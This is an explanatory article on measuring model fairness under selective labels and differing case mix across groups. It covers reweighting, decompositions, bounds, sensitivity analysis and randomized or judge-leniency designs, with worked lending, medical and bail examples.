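Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, simulated doctors who decide whom to test partly from clinical signs missing from a model's inputs. They trained the model on tested patients and measured how well it ranked untested patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.378, worse than guessing. Weighting the training data using only the model's inputs left the score at 0.378. Weighting by the true chance of being tested, which accounts for the hidden signs, raised it to 0.638. Evaluation weights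 that omit a cause of selection have the same weakness.

Outcomes from outside the selected group can expose the problem. Schubert and colleagues followed up real emergency patients who had received neither a stress test nor cardiac catheterization, a procedure that examines the heart's arteries. Three models that read electrocardiograms had scored 0.74 to 0.77 at predicting which catheterized patients would need a blocked artery treated. Among the untested patients, they scored only 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days. Because the two outcomes differ, the drop doesn't measure selection bias alone, but a test on only catheterized patients would not have shown that the models could rank higher-risk patients below lower-risk ones.

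## Comparing groups on the same mix of cases

The weights in the lending examples made each group's borrowers resemble that group's applicants. Evaluators also use weights to make the groups resemble each other. If one group contains more hard cases than another, a model's results will differ between them even if the sample is perfectly representative and no better model is possible.

Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant has a long or a short credit history. In both groups, 90% of applicants with long histories would repay, as would 40% of those with short histories. The most accurate rule is to approve everyone with a long history and refuse everyone else. This rule is correct for 90% of applicants with long histories and 60% of those with short histories.

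| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with long histories | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |

No other rule based on credit history would be more accurate for either group, but this rule violates equalized odds by a wide margin. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness when data accurately reflect an unequal society. They limit the argument to cases where accurate predictions for every group serve fairness, and they accept that an accurate model can still do harm.

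### When performance should be equal

Pfohl and colleagues work out which differences between groups could explain unequal performance. Let V be something the evaluator can match the groups on, such as the features X, the outcome Y or the model's score R. V explains the difference if

P(R, Y | V, A) = P(R, Y | V)

In words, people with the same V have the same pattern of scores and outcomes whatever their group. Any metric that depends only on scores and outcomes will therefore be equal across groups once they have the same mix of V. The table lists what an evaluator can match on to guarantee this.

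| How the groups differ | Model that doesn't use group | Model that uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Only in their mix of features | Features, or scores if the model is optimal | Features or scores, if the model is optimal |
| Only in how common the outcome is | Outcomes | Scores, if the model is optimal |
| People with the same features have different outcome rates for some other reason | Nothing | Scores, if the model is optimal |

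"Optimal" again means Bayes-optimal. The second row describes a disease that causes the same symptoms in men and women but is more common in one sex. The lender above belongs in the first row, so matching the groups on credit history would remove every gap. In every row, even an optimal model may perform differently across groups if they are not matched.

### Splitting a gap in two

The weighting method comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, who wanted to know why models do worse on new data than on their training data. They compare the two datasets on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to the kinds of people who are common in both. The same arithmetic works for two groups. If p(v) and q(v) are the shares of each group with value v, the shared distribution is

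s(v) ∝ p(v) × q(v) / (p(v) + q(v))

Suppose a representative sample of creditworthy applicants gives these results for a new model.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with long histories | 80% | 40% |
| Approved, among those with long histories | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, among those with short histories | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate, raw | 82% | 60% |
| True positive rate on the shared mix | 75.6% | 72% |

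The formula gives 0.267 for long histories and 0.15 for short ones, so 64% of people in the shared mix have long histories. The raw gap of 22 percentage points then splits into three parts:

82 − 60 = (82 − 75.6) + (75.6 − 72) + (72 − 60) = 6.4 + 3.6 + 12

The outer terms, 18.4 points in total, come from the difference in case mix. The middle term comes from a difference in performance within strata, because among creditworthy applicants with short histories, the model approves women at a lower rate than men.

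To produce the shared mix, the evaluator weights each man by the chance that someone with his credit history is a woman, in a population with equal numbers of men and women. That chance is 1/3 for long histories and 3/4 for short ones. Each woman's weight is the chance that someone with her history is a man, which is 2/3 for long histories and 1/4 for short ones. With many features, a classifier can estimate these chances, as it did for the weights in the previous section. Weights defined this way can't exceed 1, which avoids extreme values.

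The example matches only creditworthy people because the true positive rate is calculated only from them. Matching all applicants on credit history would give creditworthy men and women the same mix of credit histories only if men and women with the same history repay equally often.

Pfohl and colleagues use a variant that compares each group with the whole population, weighted to have that group's mix. Their statistic is

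Tₐ = metric in group a − metric in the population, weighted by P(A = a | V)

If V explains the difference in performance, Tₐ should be zero apart from chance. The size of Tₐ is harder to interpret because the population includes the group itself. With equal numbers of men and women in the example, the weighted population has a true positive rate of 61.5%, only 1.5 points above women's 60%. Men with women's mix of histories would have a rate of 66%, which is 6 points above women's. Tₐ is smaller than this gap because three-quarters of the people with short histories are women, so it mostly compares women with themselves.

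The problem is worst when features almost reveal a person's group. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group under test, and Tₐ is close to zero however badly the model treats that group. Pfohl and colleagues report that matching on features explains performance differences in this situation, but an evaluator should take such a result as a sign that the groups overlap too little to compare.

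### Hard cases and badly learned cases

A gap caused by case mix is sometimes avoidable. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighting can't distinguish people whose outcomes are hard to predict from people the model has learned too little about. For example, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using census records of people aged 25 or under, then tested it on the general population, where it was 66% accurate. Their method correctly attributed the drop in performance to the mix of ages. But a model trained on people of all ages was 73% accurate, so much of the difficulty came from the training data.

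Conversely, a gap within strata can come from a difference in case mix that nobody recorded. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately left education out of a model trained in West Virginia. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in how features relate to employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginians, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

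So "optimal" means optimal given the features the developer chose to collect. If the lender started recording rent payments, some people with short credit histories might become easy cases.

### Whose mix of cases

The shared distribution is only one possible standard. In the example of creditworthy men and women, the gap is 2 points if both have men's mix of histories, 4 points if both have the mix of the combined population, and 6 points if both have women's mix. The gap grows with the share of short histories because the model treats men and women differently only when their histories are short.

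Economists have faced this problem in studies of pay. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition splits a wage gap into two parts, one from differences in characteristics such as education and the other from differences in how those characteristics relate to pay. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) calls these the composition effect and the structure effect. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that explaining gaps in model performance is a similar task.

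The choice of standard can even reverse the conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found this with death rates in intensive care in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* In one set of patients, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's, a difference that could be due to chance. Starting from women, the analysis implied that having men's characteristics would raise women's death rate by 2.1 points, so case mix seemed to explain most of the gap. Starting from men, it implied that men's characteristics lowered their death rate by 0.7 points, though this was not statistically different from zero.

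Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one of the two components changed sign in 27 subsets, and the change was statistically significant at the 5% level in two of them. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, this happened in 76 subsets, and the change was significant in 19. Better models and more data therefore don't remove the problem, so they advise analysts always to report both directions. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions depended little on the exact formula for the shared distribution, but all the formulas they considered give more weight to people common to both populations.

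A small change to the lending example produces a reversal. If the model approved 95% of creditworthy women with long histories instead of 90%, women would be 2 points ahead of men using the men's mix and 4 points behind using the women's mix. The results for each stratum show why the two comparisons differ, so an evaluator should publish them too.

### The experiments of Pfohl and colleagues

Pfohl and colleagues tested their table on simulated data with two groups and one feature. They created seven settings, including one in which the feature's values barely overlapped between the groups. In each setting, they trained a model that ignored group, a model that used group as an input, and a separate model for each group. The metrics included log loss, sensitivity, specificity and precision.

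The results generally matched the table. For models that ignored group, matching on features removed the gap in log loss only when the groups differed solely in their features or barely overlapped. Matching on outcomes removed the gap only when the model ignored group and the groups differed solely in how common the outcome was. Matching on scores removed the gap whenever scores meant the same thing in both groups.

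In the published setting where only the outcome rate differs, 50% of one group have the outcome and 10% of the other. The best model that ignores group has a true positive rate of about 72% and a false positive rate of about 8% in both groups. Its accuracy works out at 82% in the first group and 90% in the second, and its precision at 90% and 51%. The model therefore looks worse for the first group if an evaluator checks only accuracy, and worse for the second if they check only precision.

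The real-data experiments used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 and compared six racial and ethnic groups on two tasks.

| | Income above $50,000 | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 950,197 | 729,432 |
| Lowest rate | 20.0% (Hispanic) | 28.6% (Asian) |
| Highest rate | 50.4% (white) | 50.7% (Black) |
| Benefit of telling the model a person's group | Minor | Better predictions for nearly all groups |
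| Do features explain the performance gaps? | To a greater degree | Generally not |

In the insurance task, people with the same recorded features had different coverage rates depending on race or ethnicity, so matching on those features couldn't make the groups comparable. The experiment doesn't identify the missing factor. Pfohl and colleagues built the simulations to fit the theory, and nobody knows the true causal structure of the census data, so neither experiment shows how often case mix explains the gaps found in real audits. They also left out the survey weights, so their figures may not represent Californians.

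### Chest X-rays

Case mix matters in a dispute about models that read chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* compared how often models missed disease in different groups of patients by wrongly labelling their scans "no finding". Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that the groups in such test sets differed in age and in how common disease was. They resampled the test scans to balance race, age and disease prevalence, then ran the same models again. These are their results for MIMIC-CXR, one of two large datasets.

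| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled "no finding", original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Wrongly labelled "no finding", resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion detected, original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Pleural effusion detected, resampled | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| False alarms for effusion, original | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| False alarms for effusion, resampled | 22% | 22% | 16% |

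The gap in "no finding" errors mostly disappeared, and in the other dataset, CheXpert, it disappeared entirely. The gap in detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, mostly remained. For that condition, the model detected fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms among Black patients, as if it applied a stricter cut-off to them.

Changing only how common "no finding" is within a group could not have changed these error rates, for the reason given in the invariance table. The improvement must have come from changes in patients' ages or in something else the resampling affected, such as the mix of diseases among ill patients. The original figures still matter because a hospital with these patients would, if it used the model, wrongly clear a quarter of its Black patients who had a disease.

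### Matched test samples

In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a test set with comparable groups by matching instead of weighting. In ordinary propensity score matching, a researcher uses each person's features to estimate their chance of belonging to one of the groups, then pairs people from different groups who have similar chances. The paired groups should have a similar mix of features.

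They used six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, the Portuguese bank's marketing data, German credit records, a survey of medical care and the records of 297 heart patients. Two of them allowed comparisons by both sex and race, so there were eight comparisons in all. The results for men and women in Adult were typical in some respects.

| | Full test set | Matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test set | 100% | 19% |
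| Accuracy | 83% | 91% |
| Gap in positive predictions | 19 points | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 23 points | 3 points |

The gap in positive predictions fell to zero in all eight comparisons, and the gap in true positive rates fell by 58% on average. A third measure, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, rose by 56% on average because it grew sevenfold for the heart patients, whose test set had only about 89 people. In the other seven comparisons, it fell by 21% on average.

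These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the "propensity" model in the published algorithm predicts the outcome rather than the person's group. The algorithm therefore pairs men and women with similar predicted incomes, which almost guarantees that the gap in positive predictions disappears. Peng and colleagues infer that the matched people do not suffer discrimination and that the unmatched people are more likely to, but this doesn't follow. If a model underestimated every woman's income, the algorithm could still produce pairs with equal predictions by matching each woman to a man with poorer prospects.

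Even with a proper propensity score, a result for 19% of the test set leaves out the other 81%. Peng and colleagues suggest a useful way to show this, by plotting how the fairness metric changes as the share of unmatched people in the test set rises.

### When the mix itself is unjust

The main objection to all these methods is that the difference in case mix may be part of the injustice. If women have short credit histories because banks used to refuse them loans, matching on credit history removes 18.4 of the 22 points in the example and makes the lender's problem look small. The objection is strongest when the same institution caused the difference, because it can then use the effects of its past conduct to excuse its present results.

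*The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) gives health researchers a framework for deciding what to adjust for. It separates allowable covariates, which can differ between groups without making the outcome inequitable, from non-allowable ones. For treatment decisions, clinical need is allowable, but income usually isn't. Adjusting for income would make groups "similar on the very factors that are implicated in disparity".

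*Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* cites a study of outcomes after emergency surgery in which adjusting for the hospital, as well as for patients' characteristics, substantially reduced the estimated gap between Black and white patients. If Black patients more often end up in worse hospitals, the estimate adjusted for hospital leaves out that cause of the disparity, but comparing it with the estimate adjusted only for patients' characteristics reveals it.

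But leaving out an adjustment can hide injustice too. Jackson and colleagues discuss high blood pressure, which is harder to control in older people. Suppose doctors control it in 70% of younger white patients and 50% of older ones, and in 65% of younger Black patients and 45% of older ones. If half of the white patients and 80% of the Black patients are young, the overall rate is 60% for white patients and 61% for Black patients. Without an adjustment for age, Black patients appear slightly better off, even though they do worse in both age groups.

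The raw gap shows how outcomes differ between the groups as things are, while the adjusted gap shows whether the model does worse for one group among people in similar circumstances. An evaluator should report both, because a regulator might overlook a large harm if given only the adjusted gap, and a developer without that gap might try to fix a model that isn't the cause.

This reply answers the objection only if readers don't treat the adjusted figure as the final judgement on fairness. Calling 18.4 points "explained by credit history" can sound like calling them acceptable, which is a separate moral judgement. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* describes the choice of covariates as a value judgement and uses two sets of them. An evaluator can likewise report the raw gap, the gap after matching on allowable features, and the gap after matching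 on everything recorded. Readers who disagree about what is allowable can then find the figure that fits their view.

### Matching the mix to the question

| Question | What to match on |
|---|---|
| How often does the system fail members of each group as things are? | Nothing |
| Is there a gap among people who are alike in every respect that may legitimately matter? | Allowable features |
| Does the model do worse for one group among people with the same recorded features? | All recorded features |
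| Is accuracy or precision unequal only because the outcome is more common in one group? | Outcomes |
| Does a score mean the same thing in every group? | Scores |

The evaluator also has to choose whose mix to use. The disadvantaged group's mix suits a claim about harm to that group, because it leaves the group's own results unchanged and shows how other people would fare in its circumstances. The advantaged group's mix suits a question about what gap would remain if circumstances became equal, though the answer assumes that the model's error rates within each stratum would stay the same. With three or more groups, the mix of the whole reference population gives every group the same standard.

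Cai and colleagues' shared distribution is best when the groups have little overlap, because it relies on the kinds of people found in both groups. It describes a population that doesn't exist, so an evaluator shouldn't use it to estimate how many people a model harms.

If the data are also a selected sample, an evaluator needs to correct for that selection before matching the groups to each other. In their design, Jackson and colleagues first sample people to represent the population of interest, then balance the allowable covariates. A lender that skipped the first step would be comparing matched groups of male and female past borrowers, and the result might not hold for applicants.

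## What to do when selection depends on unrecorded facts

Weighting can't remove selection bias that comes from unrecorded facts. If loan officers relied partly on their impressions of applicants at interviews and kept no notes, an evaluator can't tell from the files how much approved applicants differ from refused applicants with identical files. This difference can even bias a model towards the group the officers disfavoured, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. The evaluator can calculate how far off the metric could be, or try to collect some of the missing outcomes.

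### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 1,000 men apply to a lender, which knows the outcomes for 600 of them. Of these, 480 repaid, and the lender's new model accepts 432 of the 480, a true positive rate of 0.90. It also accepts 48 of the 120 who defaulted. Of the 400 men with unknown outcomes, it accepts 100 and refuses 300. If a of those 100 would repay, and b of the 300, the true positive rate among all 1,000 applicants is

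(432 + a) / (480 + a + b)

The lowest possible value is 432/780, or 0.55, which occurs if none of the 100 would repay and all of the 300 would. The highest is 532/580, or 0.92, in the opposite case. These limits require no assumption about how the loan officers chose, and the lender's records are consistent with any value between them. The same method works for the other rates.

| Rate for men | Known outcomes only | All 1,000 applicants |
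|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.67 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.92 |

The lender knows the approval rate exactly because it can run the model on every application. Precision has a fairly narrow range because only 100 of the 580 men the model accepts have unknown outcomes. The recorded true positive rate of 0.90 is near the top of its range, so it could be a large overestimate but not a large underestimate.

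A fairness metric compares groups, so suppose 1,000 women also apply, and the lender knows the outcomes for 500. Of these, 375 repaid, and the model accepts 315 of them, a true positive rate of 0.84. The model also accepts 100 of the 500 women with unknown outcomes. Depending on which of those 500 would repay, the true positive rate for all the women is between 0.41 and 0.87. The recorded gap is 6 percentage points in men's favour, but the true gap could be anything from 51 points in men's favour to 32 points in women's.

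### Narrowing the range

The extremes are hard to believe. They require, for example, that every man the model refuses would repay if his outcome is unknown, although only 40% of the refused men with known outcomes did. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the evaluator limit how different the people with unknown outcomes can be. For people with features x, the evaluator chooses a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) such that

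l(x) ≤ P(Y = 1 | X = x, outcome unknown) − P(Y = 1 | X = x, outcome known) ≤ u(x)

Setting both limits to zero assumes that outcomes are missing at random. Wider limits allow for unrecorded facts.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the model's decision in place of the features. Among men and women with known outcomes, 90% of those the model accepts and 40% of those it refuses repaid. Suppose the repayment rates among similar people with unknown outcomes differ from these by at most 10 points. Then, among the men with unknown outcomes, between 80 and 100 of the 100 accepted would repay, as would between 90 and 150 of the 300 refused. The true positive rate for all men is then between 0.72 and 0.79.

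| Assumed repayment rate where outcomes are unknown | Men | Women | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.41 to 0.87 | −32 to +51 |
| No higher than among similar people with known outcomes | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.59 to 0.87 | −15 to +33 |
| Within 20 points of theirs | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.56 to 0.75 | −6 to +27 |
| Within 10 points of theirs | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.70 | +2 to +19 |
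| The same as theirs | 0.76 | 0.65 | +11 |

The assumption in the second row is reasonable if loan officers used their impressions to pick the better risks and had some skill at it, but less so if many of the missing applicants turned the loan down for a better offer.

Evaluators should find it useful to report the smallest limit at which the gap could be zero, which Rambachan and colleagues call the breakdown level, because readers can judge for themselves whether errors that large are plausible. Here it is about 13 points. For the gap to be zero at that level, the errors would also have to run in opposite directions for men and women. Among applicants with unknown outcomes, the men the model accepts would have to repay less often than expected and the men it refuses more often, and the reverse would have to be true for women. An evaluator who can think of no reason for such a pattern has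 some grounds to believe that the model is worse for women.

They illustrate the method with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded facts suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how much applicants with known and unknown outcomes would have to differ for this disparity to disappear across all applications.

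Other forms of sensitivity analysis assume a limit on how strongly an unrecorded fact could have influenced the decision to approve someone. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the difference in outcomes, because few people can say how a hidden fact affected past decisions by judges, doctors or loan applicants. Lending involves two sets of hidden reasons, because the bank must offer the loan and the applicant must accept it. Data can also help set limits on outcomes. For example, credit records may show how often refused and approved applicants with similar files defaulted on other products, such as credit cards.

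With many features, the evaluator has to search for the pattern of missing outcomes that gives the highest or lowest rate. This is harder for true and false positive rates than for a simple average, because the unknown outcomes appear in both the numerator and the denominator, as a does in the formula above. Their estimators handle both kinds of measure and allow for errors in the models that predict repayment and approval.

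### Sensitivity analysis from a causal graph

An outside auditor often has less information than the lender. Fawkes and colleagues developed a method for an auditor who knows only each person's group, outcome and prediction, and who suspects that the data leave some people out entirely.

1. Draw a causal graph of how people got into the data. Theirs has arrows into inclusion, S, from a person's group and features, and in some versions from the outcome. Since the auditor can't see the features, a single hidden variable U replaces them, with arrows to the outcome, the prediction and inclusion.
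2. Choose a sensitivity parameter. For selection bias they use P(S = 0), the share of the population missing from the data.
3. Find the highest and lowest values of the fairness metric among all the causal models that fit the graph, reproduce the observed data and leave out no more than the chosen share of people.
4. Repeat the search for larger shares, to see when the range becomes too wide to be useful.

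The search in the third step is feasible because group, outcome and prediction each take only a few values. One variable can therefore depend on another in only finitely many ways, and a causal model amounts to a list of probabilities, one for each way. The metric becomes a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities. A branch-and-bound solver splits the possible lists into regions, calculates limits on the metric for each region, and discards regions that can't contain the answer. If the auditor stops the solver early, the limits are wider than necessary but still valid.

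Even a small share of missing people can matter a lot. Suppose the data cover 1,900 people, and another 100, or 5% of the population, are missing. One group has 200 people in the data, of whom 50 would repay. The model approves 40 of the 200, and 30 of those 40 would repay. In the worst case, all 100 missing people belong to this group.

| Rate for the group | People it is calculated from | In the data | Possible range |
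|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 200 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| True positive rate | 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.87 |
| Precision | 40 | 0.75 | 0.21 to 0.93 |

If m people are missing and a rate's denominator has n recorded people, the range is m/(n + m) wide. Of the three rates, the approval rate is the most stable because it uses everyone in the group, and precision is the least stable here because the model approves so few people.

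Fawkes and colleagues found the same order on average across 14 benchmark datasets, most of which have selection bias, with demographic parity the most robust metric and predictive parity the most fragile. For each dataset they trained 18 classifiers, combining three learning methods (logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision trees) with six fairness constraints. They calculated how large each fairness gap could be under selection bias, wrong labels, and the effects of an institution's other policies, such as the interest rates it sets. Equalized odds was more fragile than a comparison of a single error rate, because their measure takes the larger of two gaps.

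The order varied between datasets. Predictive parity was clearly the most fragile metric in the Adult, COMPAS and Portuguese bank data, among others. In the German credit and law school data, the most fragile metrics were usually the false negative rate and negative predictive parity, which compares how often refusals are correct. Predictive parity was also more fragile where groups or outcomes were more unequal in size, which fits the arithmetic above.

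Researchers trained a classifier on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed 5% of the population to be missing and 5% of the labels to be wrong. The equalized-odds gap could then be as large as the metric permits. This is a worst case, not an estimate of the real gap, because it assumes that the missing people are those who would increase the gap most. But an auditor who can't rule that case out, or at least give good reason to think it unlikely, can't use the original result as proof of fairness.

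Demographic parity holds up well because it never uses the outcome. For the same reason, it can't show whether the model refuses creditworthy people, so its robustness is not a reason to choose it.

Extra assumptions narrow the ranges, sometimes too much. In a test of wrong labels on the COMPAS data, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that every recorded reoffence was real. They then removed an arrow from the graph, which assumes that a person's features don't influence whether the authorities miss an offence. With both assumptions, the false negative rate took a single value, however many offences the authorities missed. The second assumption is probably wrong, because policing differs between neighbourhoods. Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and add others one at a time, to see which ones the result depends on.

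Under selective labels, the auditor can often narrow these ranges by adding constraints. From refused people's applications, the auditor knows their group and what the model would predict for them, and can use both as constraints.

### Ranges from knowledge of how the data were collected

Sometimes an evaluator knows which facts influenced selection but has no data on the reference population to use for weighting. Zhu, Galhotra and colleagues (2022) address this case in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*. They start with a diagram of how the data were collected and, if available, outside statistics such as census totals. They then consider every "possible repair", meaning every larger dataset that contains the existing records and is consistent with the diagram and any such statistics. The method gives the lowest and highest values of the fairness metric across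 all these repairs.

For example, the lender in the previous section accepts 90% of creditworthy men with long credit histories and 50% of those with short ones. For creditworthy women the figures are 90% and 40%. Suppose that, according to the diagram, inclusion depends only on group, outcome and length of credit history. The four rates then hold in the full population, and we could calculate the gap in true positive rates exactly if we knew the mix of long and short histories among creditworthy people in each group. Without the mix, we know only that men's true positive rate is between 50% and 90% and women's is between 40% and 90%, so the gap (men's rate minus women's) is between −40 and +50 points. If an outside source shows that at least half of the creditworthy people in each group have long histories, the range narrows to between −20 and +25 points.

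The range also shrinks to a single number if the features are unrelated to inclusion after conditioning on group and any other variables the metric conditions on. Equal opportunity conditions on the outcome, so selection that depends only on group and outcome leaves true positive rates unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues certify a model as fair to within a tolerance ε if the highest possible gap is no more than ε. Developers can also penalise that highest value during training, which yields models that are fair in every possible repair. The certificate is reliable only if the diagram is correct. It doesn't cover the loan officer's impressions unless somebody wrote them down, because the method has to calculate a rate for each group of people defined by the factors that influenced selection. The method also assumes that samples are large enough to ignore chance, which is doubtful for small groups.

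### Comparing two rules when outcomes are missing

A regulator may not need to know exactly how fair a model is if a better one exists. Under American employment law, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact as a business necessity, but the practice is still unlawful if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study how to look for such an alternative when outcomes are missing.

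Decision rules can be compared on three numbers: the average loss in each of two groups and the size of a fairness gap. A rule is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. Finding out whether a rule is on the frontier is harder than bounding its error rate, because the missing outcomes make these numbers uncertain for the rule and all its competitors at once.

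One of their results requires no assumption about how selection worked, but it covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the error rate and fairness by demographic parity. They fill in every missing outcome as if the current rule's decision were correct, which favours that rule as much as possible. If another rule still performs better, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes are.

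Suppose the current rule refuses all 200 applicants who recently moved house. The lender knows the outcomes for 150 of them, because it approved them under an earlier policy, and 120 repaid. Among those 150, accepting everyone would correct 120 wrong refusals and add 30 wrong approvals. Even if all 50 people with unknown outcomes would default, accepting all 200 would reduce total mistakes by 40, so the evaluator can be sure the change reduces mistakes without knowing those 50 outcomes.

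Liu and colleagues prove that whenever the current rule cannot be on the frontier, a single alternative reduces the error rate in both groups without widening the demographic gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also show how to construct it. Their proof assumes that the lender has seen both repayments and defaults among every kind of applicant. If no alternative passes this test, a better rule may still exist, because the test requires an improvement even under the missing outcomes most favorable to the current rule.

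Their other main result assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. This assumption lets them use other measures of accuracy and fairness, estimate the frontier with confidence sets, and test for a less discriminatory alternative. They note that it holds if a lottery with known odds decided who got a loan. In their October 2026 draft, they were still developing the statistical test for the result that does not rely on it, along with software and applications to real data.

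### Accepting some applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to find out what happens to people the institution would normally reject. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) describes the ideal experiment as choosing people at random and observing the outcome for all of them. The average outcome among the people chosen is then an unbiased estimate of the average for everyone, whatever unrecorded facts guided earlier decisions.

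Suppose the lender lends to 80 of the 400 men with unknown outcomes, choosing 20 at random from the 100 the model accepts and 60 at random from the 300 it refuses. If 17 of the 20 and 27 of the 60 repay, the lender can estimate that 85 of the 100 and 135 of the 300 are creditworthy. The estimated true positive rate is then 517/700, or 0.74, with a 95% interval from about 0.70 to 0.78. This interval is almost as narrow as the range under the 10-point limit, and it requires no assumption about the loan officers.

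These loans result in 36 defaults. Lending only to the safer applicants would avoid most of them, but it would also leave most of the uncertainty, which comes from the men whom the model refuses. If the lender had learned only that 90 of the 100 accepted men would repay, the true positive rate could still be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.92. The lender can instead give riskier applicants a smaller chance of a loan, provided that it records each person's chance, keeps it above zero, and weights each result by one divided by that chance. The interval widens as those chances fall.

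An applicant who would otherwise have been refused usually benefits from getting a small loan in such an experiment, but one who can't repay may damage their credit record, so the lender should limit the amounts and perhaps forgive the debts. Randomly releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous puts other people at risk without their consent. Performing an invasive medical test at random exposes healthy patients to harm for the sake of an evaluation. Experiments are easiest to justify when a wrong acceptance does little harm and can be reversed, such as when an employer invites a few more candidates to an interview.

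### Following up the people rejected

Many rejected people get a loan, a job or a diagnosis elsewhere. Suppose credit bureau records show that 240 of the 400 men took similar loans from other lenders. The model accepts 60 of these men, of whom 54 repaid, and refuses 180, of whom 72 repaid. Even if we assume nothing about the other 160, the range for the true positive rate narrows from 0.55–0.92 to 0.67–0.81.

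This treats a loan from another lender as equivalent to one from this lender, which may be wrong. A higher interest rate makes default more likely, so a man who defaulted elsewhere might have repaid this lender. Every lender probably refused the 160 men without a loan, so an evaluator also shouldn't assume they resemble the 240. Using outcomes from elsewhere to set the limits l(x) and u(x) is safer than copying those outcomes into the missing cells. For medicine, Rambachan and colleagues mention patients' later health as a similar source of limits.

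Following people up harms them less than an experiment does, but it involves linking personal records, often without their knowledge. It can also take years if the outcome is slow to appear.

### Lenient and strict judges

Some institutions assign cases more or less at random to decision-makers, some more lenient than others, which is close to running an experiment. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses this feature of New York City's courts. Soon after an arrest, a bail judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Records show whether a released defendant then missed a court date or was arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can know whether release would have led to misconduct.

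The data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. A rotating calendar determines which judge is on duty, so judges in the same court at the same time see similar defendants. The judges released 73% of defendants overall. Arnold and colleagues trained a machine learning model on the released defendants to predict misconduct, without using race as an input, and set its cut-off so that it would also release 73%. They then tested whether the model recommends release equally often for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

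For each race, let μ be the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and ρ the share who would do so and for whom the model recommends release. The model's release rates are then

among people who would commit misconduct: ρ / μ

among people who would not: (overall recommended release rate − ρ) / (1 − μ)

The overall recommended rate is available for everyone, so the missing outcomes matter only through four numbers, μ and ρ for each race.

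If one judge released every defendant, the evaluator could calculate these numbers from that judge's cases. No judge does, so the researchers extrapolate from judges with different release rates. Suppose the misconduct rate among released defendants is 24% for judges who release 60% of defendants, 27% for those who release 70%, and 30% for those who release 80%. A straight line through these points reaches 36% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimate of μ is 36%. They estimate ρ the same way. The researchers' own estimates come from a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

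| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the model recommends release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Recommended for release, among those who would commit misconduct (ρ/μ) | 65% | 49% |

The model recommends release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, averaged over people who would and would not commit misconduct (standard error 0.7 points). The estimate is 8.6 points with a straight line and 8.0 with a quadratic curve. The raw gap in recommendations is 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct explain about a quarter of it. A simpler regression model, based on a widely used risk assessment tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

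Most of the gap comes from people who would commit misconduct. In that group, the model releases white defendants at a much higher rate. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap was statistically clear only when the model released relatively few people. An evaluator who tested only equal opportunity, with release as the favourable decision, could therefore have passed a model that clearly violates equalized odds.

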